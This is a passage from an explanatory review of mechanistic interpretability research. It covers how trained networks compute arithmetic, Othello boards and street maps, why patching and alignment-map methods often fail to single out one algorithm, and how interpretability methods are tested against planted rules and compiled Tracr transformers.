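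The numbers ranged from 0 to 999 and the bases from 2 to 30. On combinations of held-out numbers and bases, two networks scored 100% and a third 99.5%. Linear probes could recover every step. At the position where the network reads *D*, they explained all the variance in *B*ᴰ and 96% of the variance in the quotient, both before and after rounding. But probes could recover some of these quantities almost as easily before the networks were trained.

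Darade and Thorat then replaced the information that the answer positions read from the position of *D* with the corresponding information from another prompt. A different *N* or *B* in the other prompt never changed the answer, though it should have if the answer positions were reading the quotient. When only *D* differed, the network gave the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The answer positions therefore use this information to select which digit to give, although a probe can also read the quotient at the position of *D*.

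A search for a smaller circuit found mostly separate routes for *N*, *B* and *D*, which meet only at the answer positions. Darade and Thorat do not explain how the network combines these routes, so it could still carry out the formula's steps at those positions.

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) found a similar gap in Ouro, a language model that runs its layers repeatedly. On word problems of the form *a* + *b* − *c*, patching the part of the activations that encodes the answer changed the digit Ouro wrote in 90% of pairs, while patching the part that encodes *a* + *b* changed it in only 1.7%.

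### An Othello board built from local rules

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next move from the list of squares played so far. This list does not give the discs' colours, which can change many times during a game.

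Li's team could still use probes to read the board from the activations. When they edited the activations to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to match, so the network uses this representation to predict moves.

A group including Adam Karvonen and Can Rager reported in 2024 that an Othello network computes the board state with many heuristics. One heuristic might mark the disc on B4 as flipped whenever a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This is correct if the move trapped a disc along that row, but wrong if the move was legal only because of discs in another direction, in which case other heuristics have to outweigh it. The two findings are compatible because one is about what the network represents and the other is about how it computes that representation.

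Training on legal moves does little to make a network distinguish boards that allow the same moves. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained several designs of network on Othello. The paper gives the share of top predictions that were legal as about 90% in one place and nearly 100% in another. They then trained a network further to output the whole board. Many of its boards were wrong but still allowed the same next moves as the true board. This test measures what the network learns from extra training, so it does not contradict the evidence that Li's networks represent the board.

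### Legal turns and an incoherent street map

A model can make legal moves almost every time without any information about the current position. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which players fill the whole grid. With seven columns and 1,000 rows, a model that chooses columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

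Their main experiment uses a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers on routes written as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One model learned from shortest paths, another from shortest paths with randomly altered street lengths, and another from random walks. They then defined two tests based on which continuations a model allows, meaning continuations in which it gives every turn a probability above 1%:

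- **Compression** uses two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The two routes should allow the same continuations. The score is the proportion of pairs for which the test finds no continuation that the model allows after one route but not the other.
- **Distinction** uses routes that lead to different situations, and looks for the shortest continuations that are legal after one route but not the other. Recall is the proportion of these that the model also separates. Precision is the proportion of the model's own separations that are real.

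| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest paths | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The percentages for legal turns are rounded, and none of the models was perfect. The low scores matter in practice. The shortest-path model produced a valid route 99% of the time, but this fell to 66% when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, and to 6% when they replaced 10%. The random-walk model still completed 51% of its routes when they replaced 75% of the turns.

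Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a map from the random-walk model's routes. The map contained streets with impossible directions and streets that would have to pass over others. They then added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors do not explain the flaws in the model's map.

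The tests also reveal differences between networks with similar scores. Of two Othello networks from Li's team, the one trained on championship games did poorly on both tests and failed immediately when the researchers forced it to make unusual moves. The one trained on artificial games did well on both tests and played almost perfectly whatever moves they forced. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues fixed all the seats, but scored only 0.21 on compression.

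### An accurate map inside the taxi model

A model's internal map may be accurate even if the map reconstructed from its routes is strange. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map in the random-walk model's activations. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activations when the taxi was there at least 90% of the time. They also edited the activations to move the taxi's represented position next to its destination. For 94% of intersections, the model then chose the correct final turn in more than half of the tests.

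Many of the errors occur because the model gets the taxi's position wrong. Its representations of the intersections overlap, so when the signal for the true position is weak, noise can activate the representation of another intersection. The signal is especially weak late in a long route when the destination is still far away, a combination that almost never occurred in training. Many of these position mistakes cause no error, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations.

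This also affects how to interpret the compression test. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the activations gave the correct intersection at the end of both routes. The errors came later, during difficult continuations. Strengthening the signal for the true position fixed only part of the problem, raising the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69.

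For the two models trained on shortest paths, the original conclusion that they had not learned the map still looks right. By the same standard of 90% accuracy, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections in one and 17.1% in the other.

### Accurate orbits without the law of gravity

In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, to see whether it would readily learn a quantity that follows from Newton's law.

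The predicted forces were inaccurate. The researchers used a program to search for a formula that fit them in each of five samples of solar systems, and it found a different formula each time. One depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and did not include distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

This is good evidence that the network did not have Newton's law available for new tasks, but orbits can be predicted without calculating forces. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses long before Newton explained them. For one planet and a fixed sun, an ellipse together with Kepler's account of the planet's speed gives the same positions as Newton's law. A network that used Kepler's description would compute the same function with a different algorithm, not with a collection of heuristics.

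Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found signs of both methods in transformers trained on simpler orbits. The original network had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols, which made it harder to learn which positions were close together. *From Kepler to Newton* used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training to make the predictions more stable. When the transformer had 100 earlier positions to work from, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with about 0.9. When it had only two, the R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. These results come from probes alone, without interventions.

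### When partial rules add up to the whole rule

One reply to these studies is that enough heuristics together are the rule, and this can be true. Vafa and colleagues (2024) prove that if a model allows exactly the legal next moves after every legal sequence, it also allows exactly the legal sequences. Such a model is functionally equivalent to the rule, however many pieces its computation has. But the proof requires every next move to be right, and the Connect Four example shows that a score of 99% can guarantee little.

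A large enough set of local rules could cover all of Othello, because the board is finite and a game has at most 60 moves. Nikankin and colleagues accept that heuristics could reliably predict legal moves in a board game. Othello's own rule also consists of local checks, one for each direction from the new disc. A street map is an even clearer case, since it is a list of local facts about which streets meet at each intersection, with no shorter rule behind it.

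Addition is different because there is no largest number. A fixed set of ranges and remainders can determine sums only up to some limit. Even within that limit, the heuristics match addition only if, for every input, they give the correct answer more total support than any other number. Llama 3's errors show that having a suitable heuristic for every input is not enough.

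## Why looking inside the network may not single out one algorithm

Looking inside a network can rule out many explanations that test scores cannot. For example, patching and probing gave no support to the sequential algorithm in Li and colleagues' permutation networks. But several incompatible explanations can often pass the same internal tests.

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and stated assumptions can determine a single value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to explanations of networks. An explanation is identifiable if no other meets the researchers' criteria.

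Researchers can look for a network's algorithm in two ways. They can start with a circuit, by finding a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour and then working out what each piece computes, as Nikankin and colleagues did for arithmetic. Or they can start with a candidate algorithm and look for its intermediate values in the activations.

### Testing an algorithm with interchange interventions

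Researchers who start with an algorithm usually use interchange interventions to test whether the network follows it. They apply activation patching to the network and make the matching change in the algorithm.

Suppose a model is given two pairs of symbols, and the correct answer is 1 if both pairs match or neither does. For this task, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use an algorithm with two intermediate values. B₁ is 1 if the first pair matches, B₂ is 1 if the second pair matches, and the output is 1 if B₁ = B₂. In a small network they built by hand, two neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). These are equal only when x₁ and x₂, the first pair, match, so together they can represent B₁.

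| | B₁ | B₂ | The two neurons for B₁ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run on 1011 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| Run on 0010 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Run on 1011 with B₁ copied from 0010 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 |

Both ordinary runs give 0, but under the algorithm, the swap should change the answer to 1. If copying the two neurons changes the network's output to 1, the network passes one test. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of all such swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

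Interchange intervention accuracy can be low even if the network never makes a mistake. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a network that is correct on all four possible inputs but scores 81.25% on this measure. With two intermediate variables and 16 ordered pairs of inputs, there are 32 possible swaps, and the network's output differs from the algorithm's on six of them.

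If network and algorithm always agree, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. In general terms, the requirement is

τ(result of running the network after intervention *i*) = result of running the algorithm after intervention ω(*i*)

where τ translates the network's activations into the algorithm's values, and ω translates interventions on one into interventions on the other.

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons. In a network trained on the task with two pairs, researchers found no groups of neurons that matched B₁ and B₂, but they found a match after rotating the activations, which mixes the neurons in fixed proportions. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore defines the accuracy for swaps made by rotating the activations, exchanging some of the new coordinates and rotating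 back. A function that recodes the activations this way is called an alignment map, and researchers usually train it to maximize the accuracy.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues tested both strategies on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Two of the ways to compute XOR are:

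- (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)
- (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

| Inputs A, B | A OR B | NOT (A AND B) | A AND NOT B | B AND NOT A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The intermediate values in the top formula distinguish 0, 0 from 1, 1 but not 0, 1 from 1, 0, while those in the bottom formula do the reverse.

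Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits by running every possible part of the network on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. In a separate search that started with algorithms, they tested only the two formulas above and found 159 ways to match them to neurons in the same network with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including matches for both formulas.

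The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

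These totals overstate how many different algorithms fit. They count the same formula again when it matches other neurons, and they can count two circuits separately that differ only by a connection that does nothing. The circuit test also checks only whether part of the network can compute XOR by itself, and the full network may not rely on that part. The two formulas are stronger evidence that more than one algorithm fits, because they use different steps and both passed every swap.

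Méloux and colleagues could not search larger networks completely, so they searched only the last few layers of one they had trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 circuits that each reproduced the output of those layers.

### A flexible enough map fits almost any algorithm

The matches in the XOR network paired variables directly with neurons. More flexible alignment maps allow even more algorithms to fit. For the task with two pairs, Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that computes whether the first pair matches, then computes the final answer directly from all four inputs without checking the second pair separately. The first pair's result and the final answer are equal exactly when the second pair matches, so a map can construct B₂ by comparing them. After this translation, the circuit has the same structure as the algorithm that checks both pairs. Geiger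 and colleagues ask whether such a circuit should count as implementing that algorithm.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a much more general result. If alignment maps can be any invertible function of a layer's activations, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
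2. Every layer has different activations for every input, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

Parity gives a rough idea of why this works. Suppose a network finds the parity of five bits by counting the ones, but also keeps a copy of the bits in every layer. An alignment map can compute the running bit after three positions from this copy and present it as a variable. When a researcher changes this variable, the map has to convert it back into activations, and these can be ones that produce the answer the running-bit algorithm requires. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, much as a probe with its own hidden layer can compute a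 parity that the network never computed.

The theorem's second assumption is that different strings produce different activations. The theorem would not apply to a layer that kept only the number of ones, because strings with the same number of ones would share the same activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet this assumption if their activations have unlimited numerical precision.

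The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, not that training will find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity. On the task with two pairs, rotations had much lower accuracy in the third layer of a trained network than in earlier layers, which would normally suggest that the third layer no longer contains the two intermediate values. Non-linear maps had close to perfect accuracy in every layer. The most complex maps also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

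They then used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The task, known as indirect object identification, is to complete sentences like "Ann and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to" with the right name. The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Non-linear maps matched it perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size, none of which could do the task. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. Rotations came close to a perfect match only after full training, and their accuracy rose during training at roughly the same pace as the model's own.

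When Sutter and colleagues tested the non-linear maps on names not in the maps' training data, accuracy was low. The maps had apparently learned something about particular names instead of finding a variable the model uses for any name.

### Attention patterns in bracket languages

Researchers often look for an algorithm in a transformer's attention patterns. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, examined how much these patterns reveal when the rule is known. They used strings with several types of bracket that must close in the right order, so [()] is valid and ([)] is not. The textbook method adds each opening bracket to the top of a stack and removes it when its partner arrives. A transformer that worked this way might attend mainly to the last unclosed bracket.

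Wen and colleagues prove that looking inside a network need not single out one algorithm. They study two-layer transformers in which the first layer gives each bracket's type and depth of nesting. To predict the next bracket as well as possible at every length, the second layer must meet a balance condition: the contributions of an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket must cancel. Inserting matched pairs into a string does not change the correct next bracket, but if the pairs do not cancel, adding enough of them drowns out the information about the bracket that is still open.

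Many attention patterns satisfy this condition, including one that gives every position the same weight. With equal weights, the second layer adds up the brackets so far. Matched pairs cancel in this sum, and the feedforward part can find the last open bracket from what remains. The attention pattern is the same for every string of a given length, so it contains no information about the brackets.

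Training also produced very different patterns. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers from 40 random starting points and measured the squared difference between their attention patterns on one string. The average was 2.20 for models given position information and 2.27 for models without it, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated patterns. All the models were at least 97% accurate on strings like those in training. When the researchers fixed the first layer in one of the forms they had analysed, the average difference fell to 0.24, so a network's design can narrow the options considerably.

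The trained models did much worse on strings about 16 times longer, so some of the variety may come from models that had learned different functions. The proof about equal weights avoids this problem because it concerns transformers that are correct at every length. But the proof applies to methods that examine one component at a time, and Wen and colleagues say it does not contradict work that reconstructs a whole circuit.

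### Several circuits in one language model

Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, but researchers can search for circuits repeatedly and compare the results. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) for a simple copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then A B C again, and has to predict D. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using words of different frequencies and an automated method that removes connections whose removal has little effect.

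The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, and so did circuits from repeated searches with words of similar frequency. But the differences did not seem to matter, since connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of their performance. Swapping activations between rare and common words also showed that the model represented them interchangeably.

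As a check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained six small transformers to use one of two rules, depending on a cue in the input. Their tests detected the difference between the rules, so the tests can find separate mechanisms when they exist.

They also found that a common way to evaluate circuits is too lenient. It keeps every outgoing connection from each component in the circuit, including those the search had removed. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

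In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied small groups of neurons in three language models as they answered two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. This usually changed the model's preferred answer from the final one, Paris, to the intermediate one, France, while replacing 12 random neurons never did.

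Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Often a few neurons were enough to change the answer, and sometimes one was. For some of the questions where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too. This was true of 3 of 10 such questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. Such alternatives were less common when the model was more confident, though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

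Two separate subsets of neurons may work through the same mechanism. The neurons' effects were mostly additive, so each subset may push the same quantity far enough to change the answer. The subsets also had much weaker effects on other questions, so a subset that changes one answer is poor evidence of a general method for answering two-step questions.

### Do the different circuits do the same thing?

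*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) disputes the view that different circuits are versions of one mechanism. Mahale examined whether two analysts who make different but reasonable choices would describe a model in the same way. The study used one model, GPT-2 small, and the same name-completion task as Sutter and colleagues. Mahale combined seven kinds of choice, including how to search for the circuit and how to score it, into 15,840 specifications, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers.

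The statements differed for 73.2% of pairs of specifications. The most common statement placed the circuit in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of its connections. The circuits also agreed only slightly more than chance on which examples they got right, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

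Much of the disagreement in the statements came from circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the share of pairs with different statements fell to 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for random circuits. Size also affects how to interpret the low kappa, because a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and accuracy among the smallest was about 51%, roughly what guessing between two names would give. Such circuits do not explain how the model solves the task, so disagreement between them is weak evidence that several good explanations exist. But kappa stayed below 0.05 even among the largest circuits, where accuracy reached about 95%.

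Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the search method fixed, while Mahale changed the search method. Their results are compatible if one method tends to find interchangeable circuits for copying while different methods find circuits that work differently on the name task. Neither study shows that all circuits for a task are interchangeable.

The method of comparison can also determine whether two networks appear to share a circuit. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers on short logical proofs with known rules. When they compared two networks by their ten highest-scoring attention heads, the circuits overlapped considerably. But many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when they broke ties at random instead of by a fixed rule. Overlap between groups of connections was low, sometimes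 close to chance.

### Restricting the map and stating the assumptions

The most direct response to Sutter and colleagues' theorem is to restrict the alignment maps. The theorem does not hold if only rotations are allowed, and in their experiments rotations did not match the name algorithm perfectly to untrained language models. But this restriction does not rule out the matches Méloux and colleagues found in the XOR network, which did not even use rotations.

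Allowing only rotations can also hide real variables. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that store each symbol in a sequence as a vector, with its direction encoding the symbol and its size encoding the position. Rotations cannot separate these representations. In 2025 they knew of no such case in a pretrained language model. Sutter and colleagues add that even rotations were sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so a rotation may also learn part of the task.

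Another safeguard is to test the map on new inputs and on untrained networks. The non-linear maps for the name task would have failed both tests, because they did not work on new names and matched random models perfectly. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recommend comparing every finding with the result of the same method on a network with random weights, which they consider a very low bar. This comparison rules out explanations that would fit any network, but it cannot distinguish between two formulas that both fit a trained one.

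Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want researchers to state what must be true for their evidence to support one mechanism. For activation patching, one such assumption is that the patch does not activate a route through the network that is dormant in ordinary runs. Once researchers have stated an assumption, they can test it or say how their conclusion would change without it. None of the ten papers Lin and Liu examined had a section on such assumptions. They report the same for another 30, but they coded those from abstracts and basic details, which are a poor guide to what the full papers contain.

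Stating assumptions would help readers interpret results like those of Mahale and of Sheng and Fu, which depend on choices that researchers often leave unstated. But stating assumptions reduces the number of explanations only if there is independent reason to believe them.

### Accepting more than one explanation

Researchers could also stop looking for a single circuit and treat a whole class of them as one explanation. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their method estimates whether two networks share an interpretation without saying what it is:

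1. Make variants of each network by changing parts that do not affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Measure how closely the activations of each network resemble those of its own variants and those of the other network.
3. Give a score near 1 if the variants are no closer to their own network than the other network is, and near 0 if they are always closer.

Sun and Toneva tested this on six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two count to find duplicates. They wrote each algorithm into a transformer and made 100 variants of it, all with at least 96% accuracy. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the name task, the average was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two, in line with earlier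 studies that found different circuits in the two families.

This is a good answer to the part of Méloux and colleagues' count that comes from finding the same algorithm in several places. It also suits Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying circuits, which seem to belong to one class. But it does not show which algorithm a network uses, and it still depends on the level of detail and on which alignment maps are allowed. If every map is allowed, almost all algorithms for a task fall in the same class, by Sutter and colleagues' theorem. McCracken and colleagues' abstract algorithm for modular addition groups Clock and Pizza together, which raises a similar question about the level of detail.

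A more pragmatic reply is that several explanations do no harm if they all predict the network's behaviour and help people control it. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different basic quantities but predict the same motion. In the XOR network, each formula correctly predicts the effect of every swap of its own variables, so an engineer who only needs to make those swaps can use either.

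The reply works only for the inputs and interventions on which the explanations agree. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that explanations that fit the same observations can make very different predictions about new ones. The maps for the name task predicted accurately for familiar names but not for new ones.

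## What a planted rule proves in a test of interpretability methods

Researchers can test whether an interpretability method can identify a network's algorithm by running the method on a network whose algorithm they already know. They plant an answer and score the method's output against it. How much the score means depends on where they planted the answer.

| Where the answer is | How researchers put it there | What they then know about the network |
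|---|---|---|
| In the labels | They write a rule, label examples with it and train a network in the usual way | How often the network's outputs match the rule's |
| In the weights | They compile a program directly into weights | The network carries out the program's steps |
| In constrained training | They train a network with a penalty whenever its components respond to interventions differently from the program's variables | One way of matching components to variables passed the interventions they tried |

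### A rule hidden in the labels

In 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, wrote two labelling rules, trained a network on each and challenged others to recover the rules' code by examining the networks. He explains in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that he wanted problems that solvers could not choose for themselves. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both challenges.

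The first network labelled pictures of handwritten digits by their distance from one image. Pictures at a medium distance got a 0, and closer or more distant ones got a 1. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found units that detected the image or its opposite, and the network gave a 1 when either kind responded. Casper called this a clear win for interpretability. But he had published the image as a hint, and another person used it to find the rule by experimenting only with the network's outputs. People can therefore recover some planted rules without knowing how the network works inside.

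The second network was a one-layer transformer that took two whole numbers, *x* and *y*, from 0 to 112. Its labelling rule keeps a running total, which starts at 0:

1. Add 3 if *x*² is less than 200√*y*.
2. Subtract 2 if *y*² is less than 600√*x*.
3. Round *x*^1.5 down, take the remainder after division by 8, subtract 5 and add the result to the total.
4. Add 5.5 if the total is below −3 and *y* is less than 133 − *x*.
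5. Output 0 if the total is negative and 1 otherwise.

For *x* = 30 and *y* = 40, the first two steps bring the total to 1. Since 30^1.5 is about 164.3 and 164 leaves a remainder of 4, the third step subtracts 1. The total is 0, so the label is 1. If *y* is 10 instead, the first condition fails, the total is −3 and the label is 0.

The network has 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. Casper trained it on half of them, and it labels 98.6% of the full set correctly. Its mistakes are near the curved boundaries that the first two conditions create.

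Heimersheim and Hobbhahn first froze the attention by replacing each attention weight with its average over all inputs. The network still labelled 92.7% of inputs correctly. With attention frozen, its feedforward part receives only the sum of a contribution from *x* and a contribution from *y*. Two directions in this sum mattered most. Along each direction, the network in effect looks up one number for *x* and another for *y*, adds them and compares the total with a threshold. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn called the operation along each direction a filter. The network outputs 1 if both totals pass their thresholds, so the feedforward part does little more than compute AND.

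They tested this account by replacing activations that shouldn't matter if it is correct. They took the values along the other 126 directions from other inputs, because the account says that only the two filters matter. They also replaced each filter's value with one from another input on the same side of the threshold. After all these replacements, the full network still labelled about 94% of inputs correctly, so the two filters explain most of its behaviour. But the error rate rose from 1.4% to about 6%, so the account is incomplete.

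Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that the network had not learned the labelling function. They thought it had memorised its training examples in compressed form and interpolated the rest, so nobody could feasibly read the function's code from the network's weights.

Casper declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk" because he had asked for the code, and the solvers had instead made a strong case that it couldn't be found. He thought it would be wrong to reject such a thorough explanation. He also took the result as evidence against the idea that networks generally learn programs, which he thinks researchers encourage by studying hand-picked tasks. Since the result comes from one network, it shows that interpolation can happen but doesn't establish how common it is. Casper also wanted to know why the errors clustered around the curves when the network had handled the irregular bars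 from the remainder step so well.

A later analysis of the same network reached a different conclusion. For a fixed *x*, the label changes at most twice as *y* increases, so there are six possible patterns. According to this analysis, the network learns which pattern each *x* requires and builds it from a few simple operations, such as favouring 0 above some value of *y*. Four of the 1,024 feedforward neurons, picked by hand, were enough to reproduce the network's answer on 98.7% of inputs.

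Attention also did more than Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had expected. The network gave its original answer on 92.9% of inputs when all eight attention heads were frozen, and on 98.9% when two were left unfrozen. These two seem to carry information about *y*. The analyst suggested that the network has a coherent algorithm but only roughly locates the points where the label changes, by matching patterns.

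The analyst also set the weights of another transformer by hand so that it used this method and matched the labelling rule perfectly. This shows that the method can work but, as the analyst acknowledged, it doesn't show that the trained network uses it. The two accounts overlap, since in both, neurons apply thresholds to sums of contributions from *x* and *y*. Casper's code can't show which account is right where they differ, because it gives the correct label for every input, while both accounts are about how the network arrives at nearly the same labels.

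### How scoring against the rule can reward the wrong method

Suppose 100 networks fit a planted rule perfectly, but only 70 of them implement it. One method identifies the true mechanism in 90% of those 70 and 90% of the other 30, and never reports the planted rule where it is absent. Another method always reports the planted rule, regardless of the network.

| Method | Correct on the 70 networks with the rule | Correct on the other 30 | Score against the planted rule | True accuracy |
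|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examines the network | 63 | 27 | 63 | 90% |
| Always reports the textbook rule | 70 | 0 | 100 | 70% |

Scoring against the planted rule ranks the worse method first, because it counts 27 correct answers as mistakes. A perfect method would score only 70. A score of 63 could also come from a method that was right about the same 63 networks and wrong about all the others. Researchers could correct the scores if they knew which networks implemented the rule, but the methods being tested are meant to determine that.

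The numbers are invented, but the situation is realistic. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks to combine permutations of five objects, and 45 of them did not fit the researchers' full explanation. Casper's challenge also illustrates the scoring problem, because a strict comparison with his code would have given no credit to the solution he thought deserved to win.

### Truth about the data and truth about the model

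*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of ground truth. One is the set of features that determine the correct label in the process that generated the data. The other is the set of features that influence the model's predictions, even if the model relies on a misleading correlation.

Bench-Capon's welfare networks ignored distance from the hospital, although the rule behind their data used it. An explanation that lists distance is therefore true of the data but false of the networks.

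Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that a test of explanation methods should use the truth about the model, and they criticise several earlier benchmarks for defining the answer without reference to it. They measure the importance of part of an input by removing it:

importance of part *S* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *S*)

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's output for the input *x*. In real data, removing part of an input usually leaves an unnatural gap that may affect the output. The test therefore uses artificial data designed so that an altered input, such as a drawing of a bird without its wings, is still normal.

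This measure can miss features that matter. If a network outputs 1 when a bird has either wings or a beak, removing only one of them from a bird with both doesn't change the output, so both get an importance of zero. The measure also doesn't capture the steps between input and output. Changing any bit of a string changes its parity, so the output of a network that computes parity correctly will change whether the network flips a running bit or counts the ones. A benchmark that is right about which inputs matter therefore may not show whether a method has found the right algorithm.

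A network can make no errors on held-out data without having learned the planted rule. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained image networks on 60,000 pictures of three coloured digits, in which ink colour tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers edited single digits, the networks disagreed with shape-based labels in 26% of cases. Colour-based labels disagreed with the shape-based labels equally often, which suggests that the networks relied on colour. If shape were the planted rule, the test would penalise a method that reported colour.

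### Compiling a program into weights

Researchers can avoid the uncertainty about training by not training the network. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that converts programs written in RASP into transformers. RASP is a language designed around the operations a transformer can perform. Each RASP variable holds one value for each position in the input. Elementwise operations change each value separately, as a feedforward layer does. Select-aggregate operations choose which positions to read from for each position and average the values there, as an attention head does.

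One program calculates, at each position, what fraction of the symbols so far are `x`. For the input `xacx`, it works as follows:

| Line of the program | Part of the transformer | Result at the four positions |
|---|---|---|
| `is_x = (tokens == "x")` | Feedforward layer | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` | Attention pattern of the next layer | Each position selects itself and all earlier ones |
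| `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` | Output of the same attention layer | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

At the third position, for example, the attention head averages 1, 0 and 0 to get 1/3. Tracr turns the program into weights in six steps:

1. Draw a graph of the program that shows which operations depend on which.
2. Work out which values each variable could take.
3. Translate each operation into a feedforward block or an attention head. Many feedforward blocks are simply lookup tables.
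4. Assign these parts to layers, so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own place in the list of numbers that the layers read from and write to.
6. Fill in the weights.

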